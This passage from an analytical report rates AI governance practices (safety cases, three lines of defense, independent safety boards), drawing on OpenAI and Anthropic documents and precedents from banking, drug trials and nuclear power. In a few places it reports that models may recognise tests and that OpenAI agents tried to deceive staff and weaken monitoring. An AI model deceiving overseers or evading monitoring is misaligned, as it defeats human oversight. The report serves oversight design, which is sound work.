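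These changes are substantial, and the pauses show that OpenAI's leaders will sometimes stop valuable work. But both pauses followed incidents rather than a reviewer's objection to a written safety case. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he quit, doubts that better documents are enough. *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026) reports that he blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule, and said that the rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care.

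### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is closer to a complete safety case. It breaks its argument about misalignment (a model pursuing goals that its developer did not intend) into eight numbered claims, with a list of limitations. One claim is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that is present in all of its behavior but still unknown to Anthropic. In four supporting claims, Anthropic rates this only as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", based on earlier models, experiments with deliberately flawed training, the training process and tests of the finished models.

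Four moderate reasons can add up to a strong one, but only if they wouldn't all fail together. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than it believes. That would weaken the evidence from testing the finished models, and probably the evidence from experience with earlier models, which Anthropic judged partly by testing them. Readers can spot this kind of overlap because the company numbered its claims.

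The report also shows how a safety case can go out of date without anyone noticing. Anthropic disclosed that a classifier, a program that screens a model's conversations for dangerous content, had a gap the company didn't notice for eleven months. It then raised its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Any argument that relied on the classifier during those months was weaker than its readers knew.

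Outside reviewers have found other weaknesses. METR (2026) examined the part of Anthropic's February report on AI automating research and development, where Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe was very low. METR agreed with this conclusion, but largely because of evidence that emerged later, including its own tests of the model. It considered the evidence in the report inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". The reviewers did their job, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, but the company had already released the model.

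The August report raised a more serious problem. Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it wrote that exceeding a factor of two seemed plausible (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

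The difference matters because Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's evaluators agreed in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but they thought those models had plausibly crossed the threshold already. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading her colleagues' later assessment of the company, and thought Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed.

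METR's main analysis of benchmark scores found that progress since October 2025 was about 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. In an accurate safety case, Anthropic would have said that it couldn't tell which side of the threshold it was on. Instead it wrote "not yet", which turned an uncertain answer into a reassuring one. Whatever Anthropic's reasons were, this is the error we would expect from Leveson's argument.

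The public can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that its evaluators found most informative, because it could help competitors move faster. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) from the internal report alone, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, but a company isn't really subject to outside review if it can block publication.

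### Do the objections defeat the case for safety cases?

Supporters don't claim that the method is ready. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024), a GovAI paper, discussed what still had to happen before safety cases could substantially inform decisions. It argued that developers should have to explain why their systems are safe enough because they know those systems best, and that a regulator that asks for an argument doesn't have to keep rewriting detailed technical rules as the models change. *Safety Cases: A Scalable Approach to Frontier AI Safety* (Hilton et al., 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, argued that writing and reviewing safety cases would help companies keep the promises they made in Seoul.

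Feakins and colleagues object that this work relies on the reputation of safety cases without following the method. In other industries, engineers begin a case when they begin the design and keep updating it until the system goes out of service. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and testing only confirms the result. Much of the AI work starts with a finished model and argues that it is safe because testers found nothing wrong. Such a case may become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that justifies a decision already made.

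This objection is strong against a safety case that a company writes only before release. It is weaker against OpenAI's guidelines, which apply before and during training and cover how a team builds the training tasks. Even so, a team that writes its case after completing the plan for a run has little reason to consider a different plan. The York researchers' point also affects the evidence score, because AI companies can't count on the offshore results if they leave out the parts of the method that made it useful there.

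Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, raises a different objection. Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, he considers a system in which outside auditors can halt development if a company's case for deploying a model doesn't convince them. In his view, even a perfect test of whether a deployment is dangerous would not be enough. Thieves could steal the methods for building a dangerous model before the company deployed one, and a company that waits until it is close to danger may not be able to stop in time. Reviewing training runs as well as releases partly addresses these problems, but a case for a single run still provides little evidence about whether a competitor or a foreign government can steal the company's research.

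His other main objection is harder to answer. He says nobody knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so reviewers will have to rely on loose judgment while under heavy pressure to approve. The lack of a convincing case is, taken alone, an argument for safety cases, because reviewers who do their job would block every such model, and Westover himself lists pausing for too long as a smaller risk of the system. His objection therefore depends on the prediction that reviewers will approve anyway. The Nimrod and the warnings that OpenAI's executives dismissed both support that prediction.

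Westover would rather have the government restrict AI research directly, for example by barring companies from using any model less than six months old for AI research and development. An inspector can check a model's age much more easily than the quality of an argument. But safety cases would still be useful under such a rule, because complying with it wouldn't show a developer whether a particular sandbox leaks.

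### The ratings

All eight ratings are judgments.

| Scale | Reviewers inside the company | Mandatory outside review |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 2 (1–3) | 1 (1–2) |
| Reversibility | 3 (2–4) | 1 (1–2) |
| Mechanism | 2 (1–3) | 3 (2–3) |
| Evidence | 1 (1–2) | 2 (1–3) |

**Cost.** If a developer writes four cases a year and each takes six people two months, the writing alone requires four full-time posts. Reviewers, dissent reports and extra testing would bring the total to between five and ten, which would earn a 3. Delay lowers the score. OpenAI's second pause lasted 11 days, and the company described pausing as a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). A reviewer who finds a serious hole could hold up a run for longer than that. Costs would be lower at a company whose reviewers never block anything, but that is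 not the version of the practice rated here.

**Reversibility.** No law requires this version, and the yearly review gives the company a chance to end it. But a large developer in California would probably describe such an important step in its published safety framework, and would have to publicly justify dropping it. Companies that signed the EU Code can't drop the written justification, though they could drop the vetoes and the review before training. A developer that kept the rule out of its framework would merit a 4.

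**Mechanism.** A safety case prevents an accident only if its authors look for the right hazard and report it honestly, the reviewers see the weakness, and someone stops the work. Similar steps have failed at AI developers. Executives at OpenAI heard a specific warning and carried on, and Anthropic published a more reassuring figure than its private analysis supported. Strictly, these failures suggest a score of 1. The score is 2 because neither happened under a rule that gave an independent reviewer a veto, and because OpenAI has since shown that it can stop a run. Evidence that a reviewer had blocked a run based on a written case, and that the company had then fixed the problem, would justify a 4.

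**Evidence.** Several industries use safety cases and experienced engineers value them, but nobody has isolated their effect on accidents. This almost exactly matches the anchor for a score of 1. The offshore record doesn't justify a higher score because it comes from operators who needed a regulator's approval, so it is weak evidence about cases that stay inside a company.

Mandatory outside review would change all four scores. METR collected data at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from August 12 to October 29, and the practice would score 1 for cost if a release had to wait that long. Reviewers who followed the run from the start could work faster, so the cost score ranges from 1 to 2. Reversibility falls to 1 because the company could no longer drop the practice, although a law with an expiry date might score 2.

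The mechanism score rises to 3 because outside reviewers have already found weaknesses in Anthropic's arguments, and their bonuses don't depend on the release. They still need access to the evidence, the right to publish and the power to block a release. METR had only the first two, and only in part. The evidence score rises to 2 because the offshore record now applies. A rater could defend a score from 1 to 3, depending on how much they credit safety cases for the fall in leaks.

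## Scoring the three lines of defense

Even an honest, well-argued safety case can go to an executive who has promised customers a release date. The three lines of defense model puts other people in a position to challenge that executive and includes a check on whether they do.

In the version rated here, the team that builds a model is responsible for managing its risks, and one named executive is accountable for them. A separate risk function, led by a chief risk officer whose pay doesn't depend on releases, can demand any test result, run its own tests and hold a release for up to five working days. It can't veto a release, but if the chief executive wants to overrule it, the chief risk officer takes the objection to the board in writing before the hold ends. Internal auditors, who report to the board rather than the chief executive, check whether the model team and the risk function do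 their jobs. The board reviews the arrangement once a year.

### One release decision

Suppose a company plans to release a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, and relies on a filter to block dangerous questions. The model team tries 1,000 such questions, and the filter blocks 990. The head of research, who owns the risk, could stop the release if she decided that ten misses were too many, but she thinks 99% is good enough and asks for approval.

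Staff in the risk function ask to see the questions as well as the score, and notice that each question is a single message. They write 200 conversations that approach a dangerous subject gradually, and the filter blocks only 150 of them. The chief risk officer holds the release and asks for a repair that will take three weeks. The chief executive can agree or take the dispute to the board, so the risk function can stop the release only by persuading one of them.

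The internal auditors have no part in that week's argument. Four months earlier, they examined the last five releases and found that the risk function had received the test results for three of them the evening before the decision. They told the board, which made managers send results ten days ahead. Without that change, nobody would have had time to write the 200 conversations. Auditors can warn the board immediately if they learn that a model is about to be released without any review, but most of their work affects later releases.

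### Who would fill the roles

At a frontier developer, the risk owners would be the researchers who lead individual projects and, above them, a single executive such as the chief scientist, because two executives who share a risk can each assume that the other has dealt with it. The risk function would consist of a chief risk officer's team, with help from lawyers and compliance staff. It would have to exclude the safety researchers who build the safeguards. Big technology companies already have internal auditors, who would need to learn about AI. Younger AI companies have the AI knowledge but would have to create an audit team.

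Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, explains that a board would want an internal audit team because directors otherwise depend on executives for information about risks that those executives have taken. Auditors could identify risk practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture and act as a contact point for whistleblowers. Schuett means a permanent team that reports directly to the board, not just any audit carried out by employees.

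Ben Robinson and James Ginns propose a similar structure in *Transforming risk governance at frontier AI companies*. According to a ChatGPT summary of their report, published by Pascal's Chatbot Q&As as *GPT-4o*, they want companies to have a central risk team under a chief risk officer, and they want governments to require risk offices, internal audit and yearly external audits. According to the same summary, they also recommend, more cautiously, that companies experiment with the three lines and share what they learn.

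### What OpenAI and Anthropic have instead

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes the full three-lines model in its current public framework. The table compares OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, with the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026.

| Role | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Owning the risk | The framework assigns legal responsibility to two OpenAI companies, not to a named executive | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision |
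| Challenging the owner | A Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations | Staff comment on draft risk reports, and outsiders usually do too |
| Auditing | Yearly assessment of the framework, plus outside security audits | Regular internal review, and an outside review of procedure about once a year |
| Informing the board | Directors see material changes to the framework | Directors receive each risk report and decision after approval |

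OpenAI's advisory group comes closest to a risk function. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) gave the company only 50% for its ability to challenge management, partly because OpenAI's leaders had reserved the right to decide without the group. The newer framework includes no chief risk officer or internal audit function, but it is the public summary of a longer document, so regulators may have seen a fuller division of roles.

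Anthropic has a dedicated officer, but the job combines duties that the three lines model would separate. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions about models, oversees the policy that governs those decisions, interprets it when it is unclear and receives reports of breaches. Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether the officer was there to make decisions or to challenge them. Anthropic has added some protection by letting staff report a breach to an executive who doesn't answer to the officer, and by sending complaints about the officer to a director as well. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that competitors pose similar risks anyway, the board and a separate trust must approve the risk report.

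Other developers had documented even less. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of twelve companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, a zero for internal audit, and found no established central risk function at any of them. Microsoft scored highest on audit, at 50%, because its framework falls under the company's general internal audit. However, the auditors might check only whether staff followed procedure.

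Governance also had the largest gap between the median company, at 20%, and a hypothetical company that copied the best practice of its peers, at 75%. Most developers could therefore improve a great deal by adopting practices their peers already use. The grades are based on documents, so they may miss auditors that a company has but doesn't mention. Grades can also change quickly. xAI scored 75% for clear risk owners in the July 2025 table from the Future of Life Institute and 25% in December, after it rewrote its framework, although stricter grading could also explain some of the drop.

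### The record in banking

Nearly all banks use the model, so researchers have hardly any banks without it to compare, even though two decades of use should make banks the best source of evidence. In a 2021 survey of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, Bantleon and colleagues found that 96% of those at financial institutions had adopted it. Most of what researchers know therefore comes from disasters or from differences in how strong each bank's version is.

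The harshest criticism of the three lines of defense model came from Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, set up after banks rigged the LIBOR interest rate. In *Changing Banking for Good* (2013), the commission wrote that the model had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security." It found that responsibilities had become blurred, that risk, compliance and audit staff lacked the status to challenge colleagues who brought in revenue, and that many banks had followed the process without using judgment. The commission concentrated on banks that had failed or misbehaved, so its findings show how the model fails but not how often.

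Credit Suisse is another example. In March 2021, it lost about $5.5 billion on a single client, the investment firm Archegos. The bank hired the law firm Paul, Weiss to investigate. The lawyers found no fraud, but they found that Archegos had exceeded its risk limits by wide margins for long periods, and that people in both the trading business and the separate risk function knew it. These people were trying to get Archegos to put up more collateral, but Archegos kept putting them off. Better information would not have helped much, because the people who already knew about the problem didn't force a decision.

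In *Three Lines of Defence* (2018), Howard Davies, a former chairman of Britain's financial regulator, and Maria Zhivitskaya considered the model's effectiveness untested and took seriously the complaint that sharing responsibility among several people leaves nobody in charge. Schuett notes that they still thought no other system of risk management had been worked out as carefully. That is a reason to start with this model when designing one for AI companies, but it is hardly evidence that the model prevents accidents.

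*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013) is the most encouraging study. In it, Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli compared American bank holding companies between 1995 and 2010. They built an index of the strength of each bank's risk function. A bank scored higher if it had a chief risk officer, if that officer was a senior executive whose pay was high relative to the chief executive's, and if the board's risk committee was experienced and active. They measured tail risk, the danger of rare, very large losses, mainly by how far a bank's shares fell on its worst days of the year.

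Banks that scored higher on the index in one year had lower tail risk in the next. Banks with a strong risk function before the 2008 financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and performed better during the crisis. The index covers the standing of the people who are supposed to object, which is the part of the three-lines model that failed at Credit Suisse.

Banks choose how strong to make their risk functions, and a cautious bank will probably both pay its chief risk officer well and make safer loans. The well-paid officer may therefore be a sign of the bank's caution rather than the cause of its safety. Comparing each bank with itself over time removes permanent differences between banks, but it can't separate the effects when a new chief executive strengthens the risk function and sells the riskiest assets in the same year. An AI developer also can't use a difference in share prices to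 estimate how much a risk function would reduce its chance of a catastrophe.

Research on internal audit has the same weakness. In *Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?* (2015), Matthew Ege found that companies with better internal audit were less likely to have had management misconduct, after accounting for the quality of the board, its audit committee and the external auditors. Honest managers are more willing to fund good auditors, which would exaggerate the benefit. Good auditors also uncover more misconduct, which would hide some of the benefit, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

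Carcello and colleagues (2020) compared audited and unaudited units within the same companies, to avoid mistaking differences between companies for effects of auditing. They used a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinationals in Germany. Managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited units. But auditors tend to pick units with problems, which have more room to improve, and managers who have just been audited have a motive to believe that the audit helped.

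The banking record is stronger evidence for giving a chief risk officer high rank and hiring competent auditors than for having three lines of defense, since Credit Suisse and the banks the commission criticized had all three.

### How the lines fail, and how to tell

Blurred ownership is the easiest failure to detect. An auditor can ask five people separately who can stop the next release. If they give three different names, the company has no risk owner, even if its organization chart names one. Ownership is also blurred when the same person approves releases and oversees the approvals, as Anthropic's officer does.

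A risk function that gets all its information from the model team is harder to spot, because its meetings and reports look normal. The two groups can then fail together, like the sandbox and the monitor that shared a log server. Suppose each group misses 20% of dangerous flaws, and half of those misses occur because the flaw doesn't appear in the test results that everyone uses. Both groups then miss 11% of flaws, and a third check of the same quality only reduces this to 10%. If their mistakes were unrelated, two checks would miss 4% and three would miss 0.8%, so executives who see three signatures on a release may think it is much safer than it is.

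In the biology example, the risk function avoided this dependence by writing its own conversations. A company should worry if its risk function hasn't run a test of its own in the past year, or has never found a problem that the model team hadn't already reported. Late test results are another warning sign, and auditors can measure the delay from email dates.

The last failure is an audit that checks procedure but not substance. Such an audit would confirm that the model team had tried 1,000 questions and that the head of research had signed the form, but would not check whether the questions resembled what an attacker would type. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites the credit agency Equifax as a warning. Before its 2017 data breach, Equifax had risk registers and written policies for handling incidents, but it had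 not patched a known security hole.

AI developers' plans already limit what outside reviews cover. Anthropic specifies that its yearly outside review will assess procedure, "not substantive outcomes", although it also arranges separate outside reviews of some risk reports. A substantive audit might have caught the gap in Anthropic's classifier that went unnoticed for eleven months. Auditors could have sent harmless test messages through every route into the model and checked which messages the classifier screened. They would have needed access to the live system and enough technical knowledge to list the routes.

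### Are there enough auditors?

The expertise auditors need depends on what they audit. Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of models, of the systems around them and of governance. Governance audits rely on interviews and documents, so an experienced auditor from a bank could do most of the work. Audits of access controls, monitoring and incident response can use established methods from information security. Audits of models, such as checking whether a test drew out a model's abilities, require AI safety specialists, who are scarce.

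If each of the twelve developers with a published framework hired four specialists, they would need only 48 in total. But anyone qualified could also build models, test them for the company or work for an outside evaluator such as METR, and all of those jobs are probably more attractive than auditing. Nobody seems to have counted the people with both auditing and technical skills, but there are probably too few to give every developer an independent team that can audit its models.

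Recruiting auditors from a company's own safety team would solve the skills problem but create a conflict of interest, because they might have to audit controls they had just designed. Gomez and colleagues mention cooling-off periods as a safeguard, but these would keep people with scarce skills away from the work they know best. The option they consider most flexible is a permanent in-house head of audit who brings in outside specialists as needed. The company can then keep its most sensitive material with its own staff, although the outsiders may have to accept answers they can't check.

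A developer can also start with outside auditors and hire its own later. The British bank Monzo moved from fully outsourced internal audit to a largely in-house team between 2018 and 2024.

Even a fully staffed audit team would struggle to keep up with model releases. Companies in other industries typically audit high-risk areas once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite an average of about 110 days between major AI model releases, so three more models could come out between audits. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, up to half of the time between releases. Auditors would therefore do better to focus on questions that outlast a single model, such as whether the risk function gets test results in time and whether monitoring covers every product. The risk function can test the models, and the auditors can repeat a sample of those tests.

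### The ratings

These four scores are judgments about the internal version described at the start.

| Scale | Score | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 2 (2–3) | A 3 if existing staff could fill most of the posts |
| Reversibility | 3 (2–3) | A 2 if the company has signed the EU Code |
| Mechanism | 2 (1–3) | A 4 if a risk function's objection had visibly changed a release |
| Evidence | 2 (1–3) | A 3 if a rater accepts bank losses as a substitute for accidents |

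A company with 2,000 employees might need eight people in the risk function and four auditors. Four audits a year, each taking a fifth of ten employees' time for eight weeks, would add 64 weeks of work for the people being audited, which is more than one full-time post. The total of about 13 posts is above the five to ten that would earn a 3 for cost. The five-day hold adds little delay. Repairs can take longer, as in the biology example, but the chief executive and board can refuse to wait, so a score of 1 would be too harsh.

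The reversibility score is 3 because closing the audit team or removing the chief risk officer's right of appeal would need the board's approval. Signatories of the EU Code have less freedom to make such changes, since they must assign similar responsibilities in some form. A company listed on the New York Stock Exchange must have an internal audit function, though that team could spend nearly all its time on the accounts. A higher score seems indefensible because permanent departments are harder to abolish than a form or a survey. The bigger danger is that a company will keep the departments but stop listening to them.

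The mechanism works only if the risk function gets its own information, objects, and changes somebody's mind. The last step is the most doubtful. OpenAI's executives dismissed their employees' warning about monitoring, and a strict rater could give a 1 for that alone. The score is 2 because those employees had no formal power to hold a release or appeal to the board. It is unknown whether that power would have made a difference, and Credit Suisse gives reason to doubt it. A rater who thinks the right to appeal makes this a different mechanism could give a 3, since nobody has yet seen it tried at an AI developer.

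The three lines of defense model gets a 2 for evidence, one point more than safety cases that stay inside a company, because researchers have measured outcomes at organizations with stronger risk functions and better auditors. But they studied only parts of the model, and they measured financial losses and misconduct rather than accidents. A rater who requires a test of the complete model would give it a 1.

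## Scoring independent safety boards

A chief risk officer who loses an argument with the chief executive can appeal to the company's directors, but they also want the product to sell. An independent safety board is made up of people outside the company's management, who either make the decision (an oversight board) or investigate after an accident (an investigation board).

The versions rated here have these powers:

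| Power | Oversight board | Investigation board |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Any document, test result or employee at one company | Can compel any developer to hand over logs and answer questions after a serious incident |
| Veto | Can hold a training run or release until the company fixes a problem | None, but companies must answer each recommendation publicly within 90 days |
| Appointment and removal | Five outsiders with no shares in the company serve fixed terms and choose their successors. The company can remove them only for misconduct | The president appoints members for fixed terms and the Senate confirms them |
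| Budget | The company commits the money three years ahead | Congress sets it every year |
| Publication | Every decision within 30 days, without dangerous details | Every report, without dangerous details |

Only Congress can abolish the investigation board, whereas the company's directors can abolish the oversight board if they give six months' notice and publish their reasons.

A weakness in one of a board's powers can make the others ineffective. A board with a veto but poor access can't stop a release it hasn't heard about. Even with good access, its members will hesitate to use the veto if the chief executive can replace them or cut their staff. Publishing what the board says protects its other powers, because outsiders can object to a company ignoring its board only if they know what the board said.

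### Committees that stop drug trials

Some of the most effective oversight boards work in medicine. A data monitoring committee is a small group of doctors and statisticians who examine the results of a clinical trial while it is running. Patients, their doctors and usually the sponsor don't know who is taking the drug and who a placebo. The committee can find out, so it is the first to see whether the drug is killing people, and it can advise the sponsor to stop the trial.

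In the late 1980s, many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because these often came before sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether this saved lives. In April 1989, its organizers stopped using two of the drugs after the monitoring committee saw the results. Echt and colleagues reported in 1991 that 63 of the 755 patients on those drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebos.

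In December 2006, a committee reviewing Pfizer's trial of the cholesterol drug torcetrapib, which had about 15,000 patients, found 82 deaths among those taking the drug and 51 in the comparison group. Pfizer had spent around $800 million on the drug and had promoted it to investors two days earlier, but it stopped the trial the day it heard from the committee.

The committee's advice did not legally bind Pfizer, but Pfizer couldn't sell the drug without approval from the Food and Drug Administration, which would have learned about the deaths. American AI developers generally don't need a regulator's approval to release a model, so a purely advisory board would have much less influence over them.

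An AI oversight board would also have a harder job. In two groups of equal size, chance alone would produce a gap as large as 82 deaths to 51 less than 1% of the time. Committees usually agree on such thresholds before a trial begins. An AI release has no placebo group, so board members would have to act on a forecast, which executives could dismiss as too gloomy. The board could still set thresholds before testing. For example, it could announce that it will hold a release if a filter misses more than five dangerous questions in 1,000.

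Monitoring committees can fail too. In 1999, a committee saw more heart problems among patients taking Merck's painkiller Vioxx than among those taking an older drug, and let the trial continue. Merck said the older drug protected the heart, but the company withdrew Vioxx in 2004 after another trial confirmed the danger. National Public Radio later reported that the committee's chair had owned Merck stock.

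These cases show that a committee can stop a dangerous trial, but not how many deaths committees prevent overall. Sponsors tend to appoint committees for riskier trials, so comparing deaths in trials with and without a committee would be misleading.

### NASA's panel and BP's directors

Congress created NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel in 1968, after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts. The panel could examine NASA's work and publish its views, but it couldn't stop a launch. In April 2002, Richard Blomberg, who had led the panel, told Congress that he had never been so worried about the space shuttle's safety. The shuttle Columbia broke up on February 1, 2003, killing all seven people on board.

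Days later, the New York Times reported that NASA had earlier removed five of the panel's nine members and two of its consultants. Some of those removed thought the agency wanted to suppress their criticism, while NASA said it wanted to bring in newer people. Either way, NASA had replaced most of the panel that reviewed it, which the version of an oversight board rated here doesn't allow.

Better protection for the panel's members might not have saved Columbia. Blomberg was worried mainly about later flights, because NASA was putting off upgrades and maintenance. The shuttle was lost because foam had damaged its wing at launch. During the flight, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, and managers turned them down. A panel that meets a few times a year will usually miss such a dispute unless the engineers can contact it directly.

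Research on whether directors' safety committees reduce injuries seems scarce. Companies with dangerous work are the most likely to form such a committee, so a simple comparison of injury rates could make the committees look harmful. BP's board had a committee responsible for safety before both the Texas City refinery explosion, which killed 15 people in 2005, and the Deepwater Horizon explosion, which killed 11 in 2010. Between the two accidents, BP hired an independent expert to report to its directors on safety, but his job covered refineries, not drilling rigs. One company's accidents don't prove that such committees are useless, but they show how a board can focus on the kind of operation where the last accident happened and miss dangers elsewhere.

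The evidence about publication is better. Since 2010, American law has required listed companies to include their mines' safety records in financial reports. Christensen and colleagues (2017) compared these mines with mines whose owners did not have to comply, and found that injuries fell by about 13% and safety citations by about 11%. The records were already available on a government website, so the declines seem to have come from putting them in front of investors.

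### The National Transportation Safety Board

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and major accidents in other transport. The president appoints its five members with the Senate's consent, and the agency costs taxpayers about $140 million a year. Its investigators can demand records and testimony. They also enlist the manufacturer and the airline to help establish the facts, since those companies know the aircraft best, but the NTSB writes the conclusions itself. Courts can't admit those conclusions as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to fight them.

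The National Transportation Safety Board can't force anyone to follow its recommendations, yet it reports that recipients have adopted more than 80% of them. This adoption rate is impressive, but it doesn't measure how many accidents the board has prevented. Some recipients would have made the changes anyway, and the board could raise the rate by asking for less.

The adoption rate also weights every recommendation equally. Suppose the NTSB makes 100 recommendations, of which 99 would each save one life a decade and the last would save 100 lives a decade. If recipients adopt 82 of the small ones and reject the big one, the adoption rate is 82%, but they save only about 41% of the lives that all 100 recommendations would have saved.

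Companies are most likely to resist costly recommendations. After two commuter trains collided in Connecticut in 1969, the NTSB called for a system that would automatically stop trains before a collision. Congress did not require such a system until 2008, after another collision killed 25 people in California, and railroads finished installing it in December 2020. A count of adopted recommendations would include this one as a success but leave out the deaths during the half-century of delay.

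Investigators of an AI accident would need records of what the model did and a copy of the model itself. Some models may tamper with the records. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents had tried to deceive staff and weaken the company's monitoring during internal coding tasks (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). An investigation board would therefore need logs that the model can't edit. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification.

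An AI investigation board's independence would also be less secure than the NTSB's once seemed. President Trump removed the NTSB's vice chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025. According to Gadinis's *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), every federal agency except the Federal Reserve has answered to the White House since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026. Fixed terms offer little protection if the president can dismiss a member whose findings he dislikes.

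### Peer inspection after Three Mile Island

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a third kind of body. American nuclear companies founded it in December 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island that March. It sends a team to inspect each plant about every two years. Many of the inspectors work at other companies' plants, so they know what good practice looks like and where people hide problems.

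INPO can't shut down a reactor, and it keeps its reports confidential. It influences companies by showing chief executives how their plants compare with those of their peers, and the industry's insurer takes INPO's ratings into account when it sets premiums. Each company also has a reason to care about the others' safety, because one more serious accident could turn the public against all of them. Joseph Rees, a political scientist, called his 1994 history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* because of this shared risk.

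The average American reactor had roughly seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. These shutdowns happen when something disturbs a reactor enough to trigger its protection system, so the decline is a good sign.

INPO helped the industry track these shutdowns and learn from them, but there are several other possible explanations for the decline. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission imposed many new requirements after Three Mile Island. Many reactors opened in the 1970s and 1980s, and new reactors tend to have more shutdowns until their operators fix early faults. Companies lose a lot of money when a reactor stops, so they had reason to replace unreliable equipment even without inspections. Because INPO inspected every plant, researchers have no uninspected American plants for comparison.

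A plant with fewer shutdowns can still be dangerous. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold back the pressure. Damage like this can grow for years without causing an automatic shutdown.

INPO also had the backing of a regulator. According to Rees, INPO's inspectors had criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the owner to fix the problems. In 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's directors that senior managers were to blame, and the top executives soon left.

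AI developers could copy INPO more easily than the NTSB because they wouldn't need a law. Elon Musk has proposed that leading AI companies test each other's models before release (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). But most nuclear operators in 1979 were regional monopolies that could share their methods without losing customers, whereas AI companies compete directly, and an inspector from a rival might learn how to build a better model. Cooperation also carries legal risks. After several AI leaders called for slower development in September 2026, subscribers sued four of the companies for allegedly breaking antitrust law (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

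### OpenAI's board and its safety committee

In 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board had more power than most oversight boards have. It controlled the company and could dismiss the chief executive. On November 17, it dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Within five days, Altman agreed to return, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats.

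The law firm WilmerHale later concluded that worries about product safety had not caused the dismissal, so the crisis wasn't a clean test of safety oversight. Still, the directors had the legal power to act but couldn't enforce their decision, because staff and investors could move the company's value elsewhere. Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, concludes that companies can't rely on charters alone and need procedures that outsiders inspect.

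Better access to information and publishing their reasons might have helped the directors. Helen Toner, who left the board, said in 2024 that it had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. The directors also explained very little about the dismissal, so employees had few reasons to take their side. A decision to delay one model, with published test results, would probably meet less resistance than the unexplained removal of a popular chief executive.

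OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is closer to the version rated here. OpenAI formed it in May 2024 with Altman as a member, and he left that September. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured commitments about the committee before letting OpenAI restructure in October 2025. The committee belongs to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and can require safety measures, including halting a release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board. He can attend meetings of the business's board but is not a member.

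The committee has a real veto but is only partly independent. Its members are directors of a foundation that owned about a quarter of the business after the restructuring, so a profitable release increases the foundation's wealth. The committee already existed when OpenAI's executives dismissed employees' warning about monitoring, and the public doesn't know whether anyone told the committee about the warning. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release its model GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, as Lau and colleagues report in their September roundup. If the committee published its decisions, outsiders could tell whether it had insisted on this or merely agreed with the executives.

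### Anthropic's trust

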